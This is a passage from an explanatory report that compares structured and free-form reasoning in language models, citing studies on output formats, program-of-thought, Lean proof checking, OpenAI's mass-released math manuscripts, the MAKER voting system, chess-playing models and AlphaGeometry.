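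The labels can also be used to shorten the model's input. Each outcome sums up an attempt, so software can delete the attempt once the outcome exists, which removed about 85% of the text the model had to keep. After further training for this, Llama-Nemotron-8B's average score fell from 73.6% to 67.2%. Scores rose when Feng and colleagues deleted abandoned attempts from failed chains, but they removed only the dead ends. This method removes all the working, including steps that a later calculation may need. The cuts at "Wait" and "Hmm" can also fall in the middle of a step, which leaves a summary of half an argument.

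Dong and Fan (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning*, used finer labels, with a tag at the start of each sentence naming the type of step. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 500 examples tagged this way. It scored 84.5% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 82.0% after ordinary training on 500 examples. Each score has a margin of about 1.7 points, so this gain could be chance. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model's score fell from 50.6% to 44.8% with ordinary training and to 46.7% with tagged training. The tags may have reduced this loss, but they did not prevent it.

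### The dispute over output formats

The case against structure comes mostly from research on formats such as JSON. In 2024, *Let Me Speak Freely?* tested five models and found that format requirements lowered their scores on reasoning tasks, and that stricter requirements generally lowered them more. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, when the model answered in plain text, in JSON of its own design, and in JSON with prescribed fields. The last column gives the share of JSON replies that software could not read.

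| Model | Plain text | JSON, any fields | JSON, prescribed fields | Unreadable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.03% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% | 60.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% | 22.8% |

Claude 3 Haiku's large drop in score probably reflects invalid JSON more than worse reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo's result is better evidence that reasoning suffered, because its score fell by about 27 points while almost all its replies were readable.

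One cause of such losses is the order of the fields. Suppose Eliza earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times that for 5 hours of overtime, and the question is how much she earns in total. A model could answer in either of these forms:

```
{"reason": "40 × 10 = 400, 5 × 12 = 60, 400 + 60 = 460", "answer": 460}
{"answer": 460, "reason": "40 × 10 = 400, 5 × 12 = 60, 400 + 60 = 460"}
```

Both are valid JSON with the same content. But a model writes from left to right, so in the second form it has to produce 460 before writing any working. On a task that involves joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer first in every reply, so it was in effect answering without a chain of thought.

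Will Kurt published a rebuttal, *Say What You Mean*, on the blog of his employer, dottxt, which makes software for structured output. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kurt reran the experiments on the same datasets and found that structured output improved the results. He argued that the original study had used different prompts for free text and for JSON, so it had not compared the formats alone. Dottxt has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound because any difference in the prompts could change the scores.

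Yuan and colleagues tried to settle the matter with matched prompts, in which the reasoning came before the answer in every format. They gave GPT-4o eight tasks in plain text, JSON, XML and YAML, and report that format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. These are really 24 combinations of task and format, each counted once at a 5% significance level and once at 10%. Format had an effect in two combinations at the stricter level and three at the looser one. Chance alone would produce about 1.2 and 2.4, so the results are close to what one would expect if format never mattered. The three effects also point in different directions:

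- JSON lowered accuracy at tracking shuffled objects from 99.2% to 96.5%.
- YAML raised accuracy at joining last letters from 94.0% to 97.7%.
- YAML lowered accuracy on a programming task from 83.1% to 79.1%.

However, some of the tests were too small to detect even large effects. On questions about computer operations, JSON raised the score from 25% to 33%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Small models were also more sensitive than GPT-4o, with effects in 7 of 24 scenarios.

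Much of the disagreement between these studies therefore comes from differences in models and prompts. Lee and colleagues, who found significant losses in half of their comparisons, tested mostly open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They also separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a significant effect, and in 36 of those the effect was already present when the prompt only asked for the format. Asking for the format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by a further 1.6.

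### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

A plan and a format can both look like structure, but a plan specifies reasoning steps, while a format gives the model the additional task of producing valid syntax in the same text it uses to solve the problem.

The clearest comparison of the two comes from variants of Self-Discover, a 2024 method in which the model writes its own plan. The model selects useful items from a supplied list of general reasoning techniques, adapts them to the task and arranges them as fields in JSON. For questions about a story, there might be fields for the chain of events, the consequences of each event, the links between cause and effect, and the final answer. The original method makes one plan for a whole set of similar questions.

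Gunasekara and Ratnayake (2025), in *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover*, had the model make a new plan for each question, either in JSON or in prose. The JSON plans put the reasoning before the answer, so field order cannot explain the difference. The table shows accuracy on competition mathematics (MATH), a mixed set of 27 hard tasks (BBH), and stories that require working out what the characters know (T4D):

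| Model and plan | MATH | BBH | T4D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B, new JSON plan for each question | 63.5% | 85.1% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, new prose plan for each question | 75.5% | 87.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, one JSON plan per task | not tested | 86.6% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Large, new JSON plan for each question | 67.5% | 83.1% | 76.1% |
| Mistral Large, new prose plan for each question | 76.5% | 85.6% | 82.1% |
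| Mistral Large, one JSON plan per task | not tested | 82.0% | 96.6% |

When the model made a new plan for each question, prose scored higher than JSON every time, by 9 to 12 points in mathematics. Both conditions included a plan, so the result is evidence against JSON but does not show whether planning helped.

On T4D, a single JSON plan for the whole task beat a new prose plan for each question by 21 points with Llama and by nearly 15 with Mistral. This effect is larger than the advantage of prose that Gunasekara and Ratnayake emphasise, so the quality of a plan can evidently matter more than its format. The stories in T4D are very similar, so one good plan suits them all, whereas a model that writes a new plan for each question may plan badly on any of them. The single plan was also written with ten example questions. When the models saw five examples before writing each prose plan, Llama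 scored 86.4% and Mistral 88.3%, which closed only part of the gap.

Separating formatting from reasoning helps, as we would expect if the two compete. Lee and colleagues had models answer in free text and then convert the answer to the required format in a second turn. This significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations and lowered it in 2. Letting the model reason in a separate section before the formatted answer raised accuracy in 43 and lowered it in 11. Most of the accuracy lost to formatting comes from asking for the format, so better ways of enforcing a grammar could recover little of it.

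Reformatting alone cannot explain the recovery on graduate-level science questions, where two-turn answers beat ordinary free-text answers by up to 8 points. The second turn probably also corrected some answers or made them easier for the scoring software to find.

Changes in output length may help explain the loss. About 71% of the formatted outputs were shorter than the free-text answers to the same questions, and answers changed from right to wrong most often when the format made the output much shorter or much longer. This is a correlation, but it fits the result for separate reasoning, where length depended on the difficulty of the question and hardly at all on the format.

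### Where a plan does harm

A plan does harm when it directs the model's attention to the wrong things, because it then causes the drift it is supposed to prevent. If someone applied the plan for dilemmas to the lease, the model would look for conflicting values, and its answer would take in the boiler and the landlord's duty to make repairs.

The logic problems in Li and colleagues' study may be a real case of a poor fit, since the plans lowered scores on them in all three groups of models. Yet in Lee and colleagues' tests with logic grids, two newer closed models, GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, gained between 1 and 14 points when the prompt asked them to follow a template with a field for reasoning. Those models were answering without a separate reasoning phase, so the field may have made them work through the clues more carefully. Li and colleagues tested models that already wrote long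 chains of thought, and a plan could interrupt those.

A model can also choose a bad plan on its own. When answering in free text, Nemotron3-nano often started a logic grid puzzle by drawing a table and filling it in before working through the clues, and its early mistakes spread to later entries. Asking for JSON led it to reason in order first, and its accuracy rose by about 8 points.

### Do the gains shrink in stronger models?

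Requiring a format tends to reduce performance less in newer models. The newer closed models in Lee and colleagues' tests largely avoided this loss, and Yuan and colleagues found that o3 was consistently unaffected. But enforcing a format with software can still harm a newer model. GPT-5.4-nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points under an enforced XML grammar, because the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as a promise to solve the problem.

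For plans, the evidence is less clear. In Li and colleagues' study, the benefit grew with ability, but the five strongest models were open ones with 8 to 70 billion parameters, well below the leading models of 2026. In Fan's tests, prescribed steps barely changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's score. Those tests used competition mathematics, where such a model has little room to improve and is unlikely to drift, so they provide little evidence about dilemmas, contracts or other work in which the model must first decide what matters. None of these studies tested a plan on such work with a leading 2026 model.

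## What changes when programs and checkers do part of the reasoning?

Outside software can rule out certain errors. A Python interpreter does not make arithmetic mistakes, a logic solver draws only conclusions that follow from its premises, and a proof checker rejects every invalid step. But none of them can check whether the model translated the question into the right program, premises or theorem. Most of the remaining risk therefore lies in that translation, which researchers have measured much less than accuracy.

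### Letting a computer run the program

Gao and colleagues had an interpreter run the model's program, as in the bakery example, because models often broke a problem down correctly and then made mistakes working out the parts. With Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, the method scored 15 percentage points higher on GSM8K than the much larger PaLM-540B with a chain of thought.

The following problem contains an irrelevant number. A farmer picks 27 crates of apples, with 48 apples in each. Last year she picked 19 crates. She sells 865 of this year's apples. How many of this year's apples are left? The answer is 431.

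A model that reasons in free text has to multiply 27 by 48 itself. If it writes 1,286 instead of 1,296, it will answer 421. That slip cannot happen if the model writes a program:

```
crates = 27
apples_per_crate = 48
sold = 865
answer = crates * apples_per_crate - sold
```

But a model that assumes every number in the question must matter could write this instead:

```
crates = 27
crates_last_year = 19
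apples_per_crate = 48
sold = 865
answer = (crates + crates_last_year) * apples_per_crate - sold
```

As with the misplaced minus sign in the bakery program, Python raises no error and calculates 1,343. The mistake is at least easier to find than it would be in prose. Anyone who changes the 19 to 20 and reruns the program will get 1,391, but to recognise the mistake they still have to know that last year's harvest should not affect the answer.

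### Programs on altered problems

*Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings* (Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether writing programs makes models less sensitive to a problem's surface details. It used problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH collection, plus thousands of altered versions with different numbers that needed the same calculation. Each cell in the table gives the percentage correct on the original problems, then on the altered ones.

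| Model | GSM8K, prose | GSM8K, program | MATH, prose | MATH, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9 → 72.5 | 88.9 → 75.7 | 84.8 → 52.5 | 81.9 → 59.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.9 → 44.6 | 57.6 → 49.2 | 32.9 → 20.5 | 31.3 → 24.4 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 99.0 → 81.1 | 97.0 → 83.5 | 99.9 → 71.5 | 94.4 → 70.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.7 → 69.0 | 70.0 → 55.9 | 89.8 → 45.2 | 47.5 → 36.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97.3 → 72.6 | 94.6 → 80.1 | 99.9 → 71.8 | 93.7 → 64.3 |
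| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 97.0 → 73.8 | 96.8 → 77.0 | 99.6 → 67.6 | 96.3 → 66.5 |

When the problems were altered, scores fell less with programs than with prose in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Some of that advantage arose because programs started from lower scores. Qwen3-8B lost 11 points on MATH with programs and 45 with prose, but its prose answers to the altered problems were still more accurate. On the altered problems, programs were more accurate than prose for five of the six models on GSM8K, but for only the two weakest on MATH.

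The drops are probably smaller than they look. The researchers estimate that about 8% of the altered GSM8K problems and 17% of the altered MATH problems have a wrong answer key, so a flawless solver would seem to lose about 8 points on GSM8K and 17 on MATH. They report that removing these problems changes the drops only modestly, which is surprising given how many there are. Rounding also affects the scores, because new numbers can produce 7.4 boxes where the answer has to be 8. In a separate run, Llama-3.1-8B's drop on GSM8K shrank from 14.4 points to about 7.6 when software rounded its answers. The comparison of programs with prose is more reliable than the size of the drops, since both were tested on the same questions with the same answer keys.

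Zhou and colleagues found that the programs that ran but gave wrong answers mainly had faulty logic, such as a skipped step, or mishandled rounding or thresholds. An interpreter cannot detect either kind of error. The study altered only the numbers and added no distractors, so it does not show how often an irrelevant number ends up in a program.

The researchers also trained two of the models on correct programs, and concluded that this made the models consistent without making them correct. After training, Llama-3.1-8B solved the original but missed an altered version on about 212 GSM8K problems, down from 431. It missed the original but solved an altered version on 87, down from 167. The researchers' conclusion is too strong, because with rounding, accuracy on the altered problems also rose, from 76% to 83%. But the improvement did not carry over to MATH and hardly carried over to answers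 in prose. The training evidently taught the models to write better programs for one kind of problem without making their free-form reasoning much more robust.

### Translating a problem for a logic solver

A model can also write down facts and rules and leave the inference to a solver. *Advancing Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists symbolic solvers alongside Python as tools that a model can call to execute logical steps. In the lease example, with dates written as days of the year, the translation might be:

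```
notice = 69
left = 92
sufficient if and only if left - notice >= 30
```

To check whether the notice was too short, software adds the opposite claim, that it was long enough, and the solver searches for values that make every line true. There are none, because 92 − 69 is 23, so the notice was too short. If the solver had found any, they would have been a counterexample.

Suppose the model drifts while translating, and adds that the boiler was broken and that a broken boiler makes any notice sufficient. The full set of premises is now contradictory, and a solver can detect this. That is an advantage over a chain of thought, which can contain two incompatible claims without anything stopping it. But the software has to check for contradictions explicitly, because any conclusion follows from contradictory premises.

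The contradiction disappears if the model also writes the 30-day rule loosely, so that 30 days' notice is enough but not required. The solver then correctly derives from its premises that the notice was sufficient, but it cannot detect that the lease contains no rule about boilers.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean, the proof assistant that checked the bakery sum, can check arguments of any length. Someone first writes the theorem in Lean's language, including definitions of every term. The model then writes a proof and revises it until Lean accepts every step. An author may mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", so a finished proof should not contain that word.

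This arrangement leaves the model free to reason however it likes. It may pursue irrelevant ideas for hours, but if Lean accepts the proof, none of that matters to whether the theorem is true as written. The wording of the theorem is another matter, as this line shows:

```
example : 3 - 5 = 0 := rfl
```

The proof assistant Lean accepts 3 − 5 = 0 as a theorem. By default, it treats 3 and 5 as natural numbers, which have no negatives, and subtraction on natural numbers in Lean stops at zero. A model that used natural numbers to formalise a question about debt could therefore prove that someone who has 3 dollars and spends 5 owes nothing. Every step of the proof would be valid, but the theorem would not represent debt correctly.

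A checker certifies that a conclusion follows from a formal statement. It does not certify that the statement captures the question.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

During 2026, OpenAI increasingly combined free-form discovery with formal checking. In February, its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged that they were hard to verify without expert review. In August, the company published its model Astra's solutions to ten long-standing problems. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then formalised each argument in Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof.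 Because the formal proofs came last, they checked the arguments but did not guide the model in finding them.

On 6 October, OpenAI published a far larger batch of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results, from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems. On average, each result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

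*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%. OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

The company says the results are at different stages of verification, warns that some of the unformalised ones could contain errors, and promises to publish corrections as new versions. A representative told Retraction Watch that the company had published about half without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

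Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* points out that the three came from the group without Lean proofs. Lean would normally catch a local mistake like a wrong sign, but here nothing caught it before later work relied on it.

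Three of the 722 manuscripts have been withdrawn, but that is a minimum, since few people have read most of them. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He worries mainly about the proofs nobody has formalised, which were still more than half of the total in late November. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

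The release is still strong evidence that free-form reasoning does not have to degrade over a long argument. If OpenAI's account is right, a model working from one prompt produced well over a hundred research results that later passed a proof checker. The release is much weaker evidence about how often such reasoning succeeds. The 372 families are about 9% of the problems attempted, and OpenAI has not published the failures, so outsiders cannot tell whether, in the other cases, the model drifted, stopped without a proof or confidently produced a wrong one.

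### Does the formal version match the original?

A formally proved theorem may differ from the problem that mathematicians wanted to solve, or its formal proof may differ from the one in the accompanying paper.

Leech and colleagues reported on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. The 42% is therefore the share of results with a valid proof of a formal statement, whether or not that statement matches the original problem. The share with a valid proof of a matching statement may be equally high, but nobody had measured it by then.

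Researchers had already found a mismatch of the second kind in OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is probably correct, but the argument in the paper has not been formally checked.

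These cases show that mismatches occur, but not how often. The wrong answer keys in the study of altered problems allow a rough comparison. An automated process extracted a program from each original problem and used it to calculate the answers to the new versions. Faulty templates, rounding and extraction bugs led to wrong answers for 8% of the GSM8K versions and 17% of the MATH versions. Not all of these are translation errors, and school problems are far from research mathematics. But school problems are much easier to translate, and the error rate was about twice as high on the harder collection, so there is little reason to assume that research problems translate almost perfectly.

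Finding such errors requires a reader who understands both versions. Software alone cannot determine whether the two match, because the original question is in ordinary language and has no formal definition to compare against. For a theorem, the reader has to compare only the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. This saves a lot of work, which is why formal proofs are valuable even though somebody has to check the translation.

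### A million steps without an error

Most tasks have no formal statement that a checker can use. Another option is to fix the steps in advance, give each one to a fresh copy of the model and let several copies vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

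The researchers' system, called MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. For each move, it worked as follows:

1. Each copy of the model receives the rules, a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It sees nothing else from the history.
2. It replies with the next move and the resulting position.
3. Software discards replies that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
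4. The system collects more replies until one answer has three more votes than any other. That answer becomes the starting point for the next move.

If the votes for a move are A, B, A, A and A, for example, A wins by four to one.

The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. A short calculation shows why voting helps so much. Let p be the chance that a single reply is right, and k the lead that an answer needs. If all the wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer wins the vote with probability

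1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

The chance of completing the whole puzzle is this number raised to the power of 1,048,575:

| Accuracy of a single reply | No vote | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 0% | 34% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 0% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The vote lead the system needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need few extra votes per step. This depends on keeping the steps small. If each copy had to make 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, almost no reply would be entirely correct, and the researchers' cost formula implies that the whole task would cost over 10,000 times as much.

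The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. In a trial that ran 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, no step went wrong both times. During the full task, however, some steps were unusually error-prone, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspect replies helped mainly on these steps. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones, and badly formatted replies often came with confused reasoning. Whether or not length causes the errors, the system can discard a long reply and ask again.

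Meyerson and colleagues used the Towers of Hanoi to test whether models can carry out very long tasks, and they accept that a few lines of ordinary code solve the puzzle perfectly. That is a fair reason to use the puzzle, but they also supplied much of the reasoning themselves. They chose the strategy, decided what counts as a step and determined what each copy of the model needed to know. Since each copy saw only the current position and the previous move, a long history could not interfere with its answer.

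As with any repeated sampling, voting cannot correct a mistake that most copies share, and one such mistake at any step would ruin the whole run.

The researchers separate insight, working out how to solve a problem, from execution, and their main experiment tests only execution. They also describe preliminary work in which some copies split a problem into parts and others vote on the split, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. But the steps for multiplication are already well known. For the lease, somebody would first have to decide that the only steps are to find two dates, count the days between them and compare the result with 30, none of which would lead to the boiler.

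## Do narrow, structured systems avoid these failures?

Narrow systems avoid some of these failures and have others of their own. A chess engine never plays an illegal move, because its software considers only legal ones. A geometry program cannot digress to unrelated subjects, because its language has no words for them. But narrow classifiers also learn spurious rules, and general-purpose models have caught up with narrow systems in competition mathematics, though not in chess. Most comparisons are between systems that differ in several ways, so they rarely show which feature of a narrow system helps.

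### Chess engines and language models

In chess, both kinds of system play the same game and software can judge every move. Elo ratings measure a player's strength by expected results. A player rated R who meets an opponent rated R_o should score, on average,

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_o − R) / 400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91. Ratings earned against different groups of opponents are not comparable.

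In an early test of narrow training, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*) trained a transformer only to judge chess moves. It learned from 15.3 billion estimates of how likely a move was to win, produced by the chess engine Stockfish. On each turn, software lists the legal moves, the network scores each one, and the software plays the highest-scoring one. The system writes no reasoning and does not search ahead. In fast games on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against people, a grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model from the same period, reached 1755 against programs.

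General-purpose models were still weak players a year later. In August 2025, eight of them met in an exhibition on Google's Kaggle platform. OpenAI's o3 won each of its three matches 4–0, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*, and BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* quotes a grandmaster on Grok's many mistakes in the final. The Spectator called the quality of play woeful, although most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves. The exhibition was too short to rank the models reliably. The platform's rankings rest on more than a hundred matches between each pair, according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led those rankings, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation, according to *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*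 (Kelly, 2026).

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) provides the most recent comparison on a single scale. Each model played 32 games against eight engines of varying strength, and the general-purpose models used high reasoning effort. Queen, which the researchers built, connects a small language model to a chess network from the engine Leela Chess Zero. The Leela network's rating comes from the same study, as reported in Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026).

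| Player | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| Leela network, without search | 2987 |
| Median grandmaster on Lichess | 2730 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

These ratings are rough. As Novaknown points out, the study gives no margins of error, and it anchors the scale to the known strength of Leela networks, one of which is inside Queen. A standard formula for Elo error gives a margin of about 120 points either way for 32 evenly matched games, and more for lopsided ones. The 130-point gap between Gemini and Sol could therefore be due to chance, but the gap of almost 800 points between Gemini and the Leela network is too large for that. The study did not test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer flagship.

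### Legal moves and unfamiliar positions

Illegal moves are a more direct sign of faulty reasoning than weak ones, because the rules are the same in every position. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions of three kinds. The familiar ones had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The less familiar ones came from ten random moves by each side and did not appear in the database. For the random ones, software scattered pieces over the board. The table shows the percentage of illegal moves, with the language models at their lowest reasoning settings:

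| System | Familiar | Less familiar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Chess Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

Gemini's results fit the idea that models rely on patterns from familiar games. Claude's are harder to interpret because nearly half of its "illegal moves" were problems of notation or format, which do not show that it misunderstood the rules. Across all 1,500 positions, 30.4% of its moves counted as illegal, but that figure includes the 14.4% of answers in which the software could not find a properly written move.

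Chess engines such as Leela use ordinary code to generate the legal moves and then choose among them, so they cannot make an illegal move however poor the network's judgement. Leela's perfect record of legal moves therefore does not show that its network has learned the rules better than a language model has. The same code could reject a language model's illegal moves.

Giving a language model the list of legal moves is a weaker safeguard, because the model still has to use the list. In Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues' *LLM CHESS* (2025), models could request the list before every move, and they lost the game if they repeatedly failed to give a valid action. This happened in 71.9% of games played by models without reasoning training and 24.4% of games played by reasoning models. Against an opponent that chose its moves at random, models without reasoning training won 0.7% of their games and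 reasoning models won 45.4%. Results varied widely between individual models, and o3 at medium effort won all 30 of its games.

Reasoning also helped GPT-5 in the study by Pleiss and colleagues. They measured move quality in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. Moving from minimal to moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss from about 846 to 299 centipawns in the random positions and from about 51 to 12 in familiar ones. The model wrote roughly five times as many tokens for the random positions as for the familiar ones.

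The researchers conclude that chains of thought mainly amplify memorisation, because the proportional gain per token was smaller in unfamiliar positions. The evidence is weak. In absolute terms, reasoning reduced loss far more in random positions than in familiar ones, and the random positions may simply be harder. Leela's average loss varied almost fourteenfold across the three kinds of position, from 3.9 to 53.7 centipawns. GPT-5's loss in random positions was about 16 times its loss in familiar ones with little reasoning and 25 times with more, so difficulty could account for much of the gap. The rise in illegal moves is better evidence, as Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge.

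Narrow chess systems can also drift. DeepMind's transformer receives only the current position, with no record of its earlier moves. When several moves all appear certain to win, it may switch to a different winning plan each turn and never finish the game. It also cannot detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. Ruoss and colleagues partly fixed these problems with extra rules and by consulting Stockfish. This drift occurred without a chain of thought and was not caused by loose associations.

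### How AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof divide the work

AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind introduced in 2024, joins a language model to a symbolic engine, a program that derives new facts by fixed rules. Suppose the problem is to prove that a triangle with two equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C:

1. Someone translates the problem into a formal language for geometry.
2. The engine applies its rules to the known facts until it finds nothing new.
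3. If it has not reached the goal, the language model proposes an extra point, such as the midpoint D of BC.
4. The engine runs again. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three matching sides, so the angles at B and C are equal.

On a harder problem, the system tries many points. A bad suggestion wastes time but should not lead to a false conclusion, because the engine derives every step of the proof.

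The formal language limits what the system can attempt. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaGeometry2 solved 84% of the International Mathematical Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the first version. Its language could express only 88% of the problems, leaving out those that involved, for example, inequalities or three-dimensional figures. The system therefore solved about 95% of the problems it could express, and most of those it failed to solve were outside its language.

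Translation is the other limit. Gemini correctly formalised 33 of the 44 problems that the language could express, so people had to translate the other 11. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used an older model, GPT-4o, and could automatically translate and check fewer than 20% of a larger collection of problems.

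Duan and colleagues also tested how much the language model in the first AlphaGeometry contributed. They replaced it with simpler ways of choosing extra points and counted how many of 30 Olympiad problems each system solved:

| Source of extra points | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (engine alone) | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry's language model | 24 |
| Random choice | 25 |
| Simple geometric rules | 28 |

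The rules favour points with a special property, such as lying where three lines meet. On a larger set of 409 problems, random choice again did slightly better than AlphaGeometry, solving 204 to its 177, and the rules solved 263. The comparison somewhat favours the new system, because its engine ran about 20 times as fast and could handle cases that the old one could not. Even so, a fast engine with thousands of attempts can evidently do much of what seemed to require a trained language model. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, likewise built a system without a language model that solved only four problems fewer than AlphaGeometry's published total.

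That published total was 25. Duan and colleagues lowered it to 24 because a step in one proof assumes, without justification, that three points lie on a line. They suspect mistakes in the implementation, and a rule-based engine is reliable only if its code applies the rules correctly.

DeepMind's AlphaProof applied a similar division of work to algebra and number theory. A language model proposes steps in Lean, a search explores many sequences of steps, and Lean rejects the invalid ones. The model then trains on the accepted proofs. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems and AlphaGeometry2 solved one, for a combined 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

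### General models reach the same level in prose

The narrow systems' lead in Olympiad mathematics lasted about a year. In July 2025, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six Olympiad problems, scoring 35 points, enough for gold. Both worked in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's solutions, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

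This is strong evidence about reasoning because the graders judged complete proofs, so a model could not score well by guessing a number or following loose associations to a correct final line. The model also was not limited to problems that a formal language could express. On that year's geometry problem, the narrow system's remaining advantage was that it needed little computation. Duan and colleagues' program solved the problem in under 20 seconds on ordinary processors.

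General models had improved greatly by 2026 on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the institute Epoch AI. When the set appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its original 50 problems. According to QbitAI's report "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!", GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems (97.6%) in a corrected version in September 2026, and later solved the last one. Epoch has usually let models run Python code on these problems, so free-text reasoning may not account for all of the improvement.

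These results show that free-form reasoning can do hard mathematics. They also count against the simple calculation in which every extra step makes a proof more likely to fail, because a long proof with uncorrected errors would not have earned full marks.

They do not show how reliable such reasoning is when answers are hard to check, or when the reader must first decide what matters, as with a contract or a patient's history. Success in mathematics may not carry over even to other tasks with checkable answers. Software can judge a chess move immediately, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol remained hundreds of points below a network trained only on chess.

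### Predictions from patient records and X-rays

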